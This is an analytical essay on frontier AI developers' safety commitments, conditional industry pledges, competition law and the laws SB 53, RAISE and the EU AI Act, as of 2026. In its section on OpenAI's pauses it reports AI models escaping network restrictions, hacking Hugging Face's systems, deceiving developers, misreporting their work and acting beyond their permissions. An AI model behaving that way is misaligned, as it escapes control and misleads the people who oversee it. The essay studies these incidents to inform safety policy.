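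A careless developer's model undermines a more careful company's safeguards only if attackers can easily switch to it. Switching is often easy, but an open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill to run. An attacker who could not manage that might already have an account with the more careful company.

Attackers must also gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an experiment and another at finding out why it failed.

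The argument that one careless developer weakens the commitments of others applies least to loss of human control over an AI. Each developer's model can cause that catastrophe by itself, as in the earlier example of five developers, so a second careless developer adds a second chance of disaster. Escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. The argument doesn't fit everyday accidents either, because their harm adds up across developers.

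The argument for matching a careless competitor is therefore strongest for weakest-link risks, but OpenAI's clause also covers other risks. It applies to all three areas the company tracks, including AI systems that improve themselves, where one danger is loss of control.

A court might also reject a developer's argument that its own precautions would have made no difference. Williams and colleagues compare developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, who would have become ill from exposure at any two of them. Each mine could say that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

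Safety standards could still erode even if every company assessed its own marginal risk correctly. This could happen suddenly if one developer released a dangerous model without safeguards. If several leading companies had similar clauses, the release could give them all grounds to relax at the same time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits the drop only slightly. If the leaders scored 80 on some measure of safety and the careless developer scored 20, a company could drop to 21 and still keep that part of its promise, though it would also have to show that the drop added no meaningful risk. The result would resemble Polborn's contest, in which everyone loosens restrictions until they match the most reckless player.

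When commitments weaken gradually, no single decision looks serious. If eight companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5% and call the increase small, the total ends up 48% higher. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, calls this "risk creep" in its report on safety thresholds. It also gives the opposing argument, that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others keep using weaker safeguards. The report does not choose between the two positions.

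### The case for conditional promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3, argues that the old promises distorted the company's judgement. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a pause or extremely expensive security, employees had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. They can be more honest in risk reports that trigger nothing automatically. He also argues that some of the promised security couldn't be achieved in the time available, and that a company that paused alone today might seem to be raising a false alarm while its competitors gained an advantage.

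Anthropic's main defence is now that the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier than without one. This defence does not depend on the claim that Williams and colleagues attack, which is that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk is small, but it is harder to test and has less support. In Gan's model of three developers, one company's restraint lowers the total risk even though its rivals continue. However, the model leaves out a leading company's influence over the others, which is what Anthropic is afraid of losing.

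Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's rewrite and became more positive. They see three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more, which they prefer. They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that the escape clause had already made a real pause unlikely.

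Critics still have several objections. An actual pause would show governments that the danger was serious in a way that a report could not. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the risk reports. And if the obstacle is that developers can't act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it is. The last objection seems the strongest because it starts from Anthropic's own reasoning. A company that says only binding rules can solve the problem should put much of its influence into getting them.

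Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index graded Anthropic after the rewrite and still ranked it first. The rewrite therefore had little effect on Anthropic's standing relative to its competitors, none of which had a convincing plan for existential safety either.

### Leaders that held back anyway

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while competitors with weaker safeguards continued. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test of the model's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

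Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays" and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

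These pauses were narrower than the framework might suggest. The framework prescribes a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI let some training of Astra continue under the new controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not yet done so when it described the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it had released it by the end of the month.

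Another pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models for 11 days.

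OpenAI also gave up a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, described the problem as a trade-off between getting the model to persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority.

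OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a leading company can enforce its own standard when no competitor has agreed to do the same. It is weaker evidence that a company will do so when the risks fall on people who aren't its customers. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and lies about its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it, and it still had the previous Astra to sell. The August pauses are more relevant, because much of the harm from a model that escapes and hacks other companies would fall on people who never bought it. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident of that kind, and the pauses it has reported for whole classes of models lasted days or weeks.

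None of these cases tests the situation anticipated in Anthropic's version 3, where a careful developer has to stop for so long that a careless one overtakes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but it would be a harder test if a competitor with weak safeguards released a clearly better model during a pause. OpenAI could then use its clause to reconsider whether its own safeguards were worth the delay, and Anthropic's promises to delay would not apply.

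## Agreements between companies and shared safety methods

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed its own work but not its competitors'. Companies can make such caution easier by sharing the methods it requires, and they can reduce the risk of falling behind by agreeing to hold back together.

### Which methods the leaders have shared

Running a published safety test takes much less work than inventing one. Anthropic has open-sourced Petri, its tool for provoking bad behaviour, so any company can run it on its own models. Google, Meta and OpenAI have published the weights of models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes a test of how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. The novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without access to the model, and the difference in success rates shows how much it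 helps.

Lagging developers have used some public tests. xAI built its 2025 framework around outside researchers' published tests of biology, hacking and honesty. DeepSeek reported its R1 model's scores on several public safety benchmarks when its paper on the model appeared in *Nature* in 2025. But xAI later dropped its pass marks, and DeepSeek's benchmarks mostly covered everyday harms and refusals. METR's free template has not led DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai to publish a framework.

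One reason is that a published safeguard still costs money to use. A company that copies OpenAI's monitoring, for example, avoids the cost of inventing it but still has to pay for the computing power.

Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, in order to spread good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This should work on companies that compete for the same researchers, but much less well on a Chinese developer that hires mainly from Chinese universities.

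Developers can't safely share everything. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

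### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes shared methods, funds research and helps its members exchange information about threats. Those six companies include the top four in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index but none of the other five (Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). This is partly intentional, because the founders required applicants to show a strong commitment to safety. A lagging developer would therefore have to improve before it could join.

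The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, included one of the missing developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's audit was much weaker.

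### Pledges that take effect when enough companies sign

A company may refuse to adopt an expensive safeguard alone but be willing to if others do. A conditional pledge deals with this by taking effect only once enough companies have signed.

In an example with invented figures, five developers are considering a safeguard that costs each adopter 3 units. Each adopter reduces a shared danger, and that reduction is worth 1 unit to every developer that cares about safety, including the adopter. Each developer that stays out takes customers worth half a unit from each adopter. A developer that adopts alone gains 1 unit of safety, pays 3 for the safeguard and loses 2 in business to the other four, so nobody wants to go first.

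| | Each of four developers that care about safety | Fifth developer, if it does not care | Fifth developer, if it cares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four adopt | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| All five adopt | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Suppose the fifth developer doesn't care about safety. It would lose 3 units by signing, so a pledge that requires all five developers fails and everyone stays at zero. If the pledge requires only four, it takes effect. The four signers gain half a unit each, while the fifth developer gains 2 units' worth of customers and loses nothing. None of the four wants to leave, because the pledge would then lapse and the developer that left would lose its half-unit gain.

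The lower threshold is a mistake if the fifth developer does care. That developer would sign a pledge that required all five signatures, since refusing would leave it with nothing instead of 2 units. If the pledge requires only four, the fifth developer does better by staying out and collecting 6 units. The others could ask for all five signatures first and settle for four only if that failed, but the fifth will still refuse if it expects them to settle.

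Free tools would not persuade a fifth developer that doesn't care about safety to sign. Even if the safeguard were free, the developer would get nothing by signing and 2 units by staying out. The other four could afford to pay it to join, because its participation would be worth 6 units to them and leave it 5 units worse off. However, competition authorities might object to companies paying a rival to hold back.

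The example also assumes that each adopter makes the world a little safer. For a weakest-link risk such as help with biological weapons, a pledge signed by four developers may not improve safety, and each of the four would then lose 3.5 units. A pledge that leaves out one capable developer is better suited to risks that add up across developers, such as each developer's chance of losing control of a model.

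The fifth developer may also gain less than its competitors fear, because it learns from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the American developers closely. If the leaders slow down or hold back new models, the followers have less to copy.

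### Support for a joint slowdown in 2026

Several leading companies have in effect said they would sign such a pledge. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international framework that could slow development, stating that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

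In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei rejected a complete halt, partly because he thought authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

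Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published his own proposal for regulation in July, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as remarkably similar to Altman's and Amodei's. He also supported Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not commit xAI to any particular policy.

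These statements are weaker than a conditional pledge because they do not specify which companies must slow down, by how much, or what evidence would be enough. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors, but Anthropic decides whether the condition is met. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Anthropic could still have wanted a joint slowdown, since nobody had agreed to one, but the finding means that calls for a slowdown are poor evidence of how fast a company is moving.

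Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the company has committed to wait 14 days between training a model and using it to train the next, while Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models generally. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants everyone to adopt together. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

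### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

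Agreed limits require a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models give the correct token has risen from about 40% to 47%. This small difference matters because OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics consistently once their loss fell to around 0.76.

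Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses what it learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports the figures Kaplan uses for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's internal score for their overall ability.

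| | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they could change their training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

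*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers slowing AI development by limiting how well models predict text in pre-training. According to the paper, developers could game this limit with, for example, a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. The paper concludes that the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

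Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly, but they may be harder to compare between companies. A waiting period like Anthropic's is simpler to check because an evaluator inside the company can count the days, although the company might dispute when a model counts as finished.

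### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and similar agreements as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how these rules affect cooperation on safety. The table gives the likely legal position for five kinds of conduct, though the details of an agreement could change it.

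| Conduct | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | Lawful under Section 1, which requires an agreement |
| A company publishes a safety method | Little risk, for the same reason |
| Companies exchange information about cyber threats | A 2015 law created an exemption |
| Companies develop safety tests together | Rule of reason, with lower damages if the project qualifies as joint research |
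| Companies agree to pause together | Serious risk, because a court could see it as a restriction of output |

The law that protects joint research does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Fear of antitrust law may discourage even cooperation that courts would allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that concern about regulators may have been one reason.

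Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt the common limits on its own. That may reduce the legal risk but would not remove it, because courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do. Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead also proposes that Congress allow temporary pauses tied to a specific danger, with a public process for reviewing them.

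Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on how safe or clean their products will be. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI agreement could likewise turn a minimum standard into a maximum if it stopped a company from adopting better safeguards than its competitors.

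### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards that every member had to promise to follow. For years the association required no outside inspections and expelled no members for failing to follow the codes.

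*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and industry. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later corrected for the kinds of companies that joined and found that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16%. They also found that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. The programme therefore seems to have worked where members had their own reasons to improve, much as competition does among AI developers.

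### Nuclear operators and the fear of another accident

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that they feared one more accident anywhere could end the industry. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance covered.

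INPO sent experienced inspectors into plants and graded them. It kept the grades from the public but showed them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

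Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. INPO understood the plant well, but its criticism had much more effect after the shutdown.

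### Carmakers and automatic braking

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. In the 2017 model year, only four fitted it to more than half of their vehicles. By the end of 2023 all 20 had met the target for lighter vehicles, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had arranged the pledge with the federal regulator.

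Carmakers faced no fine for breaking the pledge, but the regulator could have written a rule instead, and the public could see each company's progress every year. Buyers also wanted the technology, which roughly halves the rate of crashes into the vehicle in front. The technology would probably have spread without the pledge, though perhaps not to every carmaker by the deadline.

The carmakers had agreed to a low standard. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour. In 2024 the regulator issued a much stricter rule, which requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians at night. The rule was slower than the voluntary pledge, since it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

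### How the AI companies compare

| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | Braking pledge | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Trade association members | Every US nuclear operator | Nearly the whole US market | Six US companies |
| Who checks | The companies themselves | Inspectors with common standards | Public yearly figures | An auditor each company chooses |
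| Pressure to comply | Reputation | Other operators, insurers and a strict regulator | Publicity and a possible rule | Reputation |

The White House accord looks most like Responsible Care, though it requires outside auditors. Embedded evaluators would bring it closer to INPO if they used the same standards at every company and could compare the results. Anthropic is already working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture to place auditors inside the company.

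AI developers also share some exposure to one another's accidents. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers and had little chance to take business from rivals. AI developers can lose customers by slowing down and may gain them when a rival has an accident. Fear of one another's accidents is therefore likely to do less to hold an AI agreement together than it did for INPO.

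A pledge like the carmakers' could work for publishing a safety report on the day a model is released, because publishing costs little and anyone can easily check that it happened. Companies that agreed to a long pause in training would need common inspectors and a regulator ready to act on the inspectors' findings, because a pause is expensive and outsiders can't see whether a company is keeping to it.

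## Legal minimum standards

A regulator can act on an inspector's findings only if a law gives it that power. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have drafted three more. Unlike a pledge, a law can bind a developer that never agreed to it. But California and New York let each developer write the policy it must follow.

### What the three laws require

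California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

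A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. xAI would be breaking the law if it released Grok 4 today without a model card, provided the model was above the threshold.

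Large developers also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. *SB 53* exempts both these summaries and reports of safety incidents from public-records requests. This protects security details, but it stops outsiders from using the documents to compare developers.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases. They may not stop covered employees from reporting dangers. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, but also left out a type of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

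New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million.

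New York still requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours. It also gives its financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power may matter more than the fines, because the regulator could fill in the Act's details without waiting for the legislature.

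The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. Developers of models in either group must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

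The Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, describes one way to meet these duties. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, releases a model only if the risk is within that limit, and sends the Commission a report. It must also have independent testers evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified testers are available.

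| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
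| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. It has had these powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

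### How a weak policy can comply

Suppose one developer promises that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts will get past its filters against biological misuse, but tests find that 3 in 1,000 do. A second developer promises to "consider filters where appropriate" and has none. If the law only requires companies to follow their own policies, the first developer has broken it and the second probably has not, even though the first has taken more care.

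SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address every subject on the law's list, and it prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company changes the framework substantially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. But the law still leaves developers a lot of freedom over what their frameworks say. For example, xAI's current framework does not define which risks are "acceptable".

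The duty to publish is still useful for adoption. It would do most for companies with no framework, if the law covers them. It also gives outsiders a text to score and a due date for each report. An audit adds little if it checks only compliance with a weak policy. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The developer that promised to "consider" filters could pass such an audit by documenting that it had considered them.

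The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments later removed this ban. Governor Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Her objection is a version of the common argument that it is too early to write safety standards for frontier AI. The argument is strong against a legal maximum for the probability of catastrophe, because a court would have to judge, with hindsight, a number that nobody can measure. It is much weaker against requiring practices that some developers already follow. A legislature could now require outside testing before release, and let an agency set the pass marks and revise them as tests improve.

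The EU's approach falls between the two. Signatories of the Code choose their own limits on risk, but the Act requires them to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a limit is too loose. This produces a real minimum only if the Commission is willing to reject a company's judgement and has the staff to defend its decision.

### Capable models below the threshold

All three laws begin with a compute threshold, a trigger based on the number of operations used in training. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure also covers reinforcement learning,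 so it is comparable with California's count.

A commenter in that discussion guesses that Anthropic's largest models are still above 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer and needs a framework, but SB 53 does not require a report on each of its smaller models. A developer whose models are all below the threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable those models are.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have covered it either, because SB 53 generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

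Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for SB 53 but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. The table shows what the lower threshold would change.

| Operations used in training | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates the model |

The last row is roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek's later models may be larger, but a company that can train good models with little compute can stay under a fixed threshold for a long time.

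Any fixed computation threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress. Later training can also make a model more capable without a better initial training run, as it did for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

One objection to a lower threshold is that safety laws burden small firms. Training costs give some idea of which firms would be affected. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, though newer chips are cheaper to use. A company that spends $14 million on one training run can afford to write a framework and run public tests, but full audits could be a real burden. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would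 be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million.

Revenue thresholds are meant to prevent this, and the federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum analyses would have exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company with rich investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, large-developer duties depend on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that begins selling in January and earns $600 million by December doesn't have those duties until the following January.

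Spending is a better sign of what a company can build. New York's original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. A threshold based on total research spending would also cover a company that does many small training runs. However, companies could dispute which costs count, and foreign developers often do not publish their spending.

Capability tests measure a model's danger most directly, but a law can't rely on them alone because someone first has to decide which models to test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using compute to screen models, testing for dangerous capabilities, checking for important changes after training, and considering how widely a company releases the model. It also recommends letting the regulator update these criteria.

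The law could require a short set of tests for any model above a low compute threshold, and impose the full duties only if the tests showed that the model was dangerous. A small firm with a harmless model would then pay for little beyond the tests. Developers would have a reason to test badly, so an outsider would need to run or check the tests.

### What a violation costs

According to CalMatters' record of SB 53, the Attorney General enforces the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The smallest company with full duties under the law has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so it earns the amount of that fine in less than 18 hours.

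| Annual revenue | Monthly revenue | Maximum SB 53 fine as a share of one month | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $42 million | 2.4% | €15 million |
| $10 billion | $833 million | 0.12% | $300 million |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $192 million a week. If skipping a report allowed it to release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain $1.9 million. That is more than the maximum fine for one violation, even if the Attorney General were certain to win. Restoring New York's original fines would help, but $30 million is only 0.3% of such a company's annual revenue.

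Besides the fine, a lawsuit could expose internal documents, and customers or investors might react to a finding that a company had broken its safety policy. These consequences are worst for a company that markets itself as careful. They are a weaker deterrent for a lagging developer whose customers never chose it for its safety, although this is the kind of developer that legal standards are most needed to influence.

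A fine that grows with revenue, like the EU's, reduces this problem. An order to withdraw a model, which California's law does not authorize, is stronger still because it removes the income that made the violation worthwhile.

### Federal testing and export controls since June 2026

The US government has found ways to hold back models without a law that says when it may do so. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order did not create a licensing system, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have done so without an existing legal power or a new law.

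On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department apparently acted because Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because the government used no formal tests and no agreed threshold for danger.

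OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

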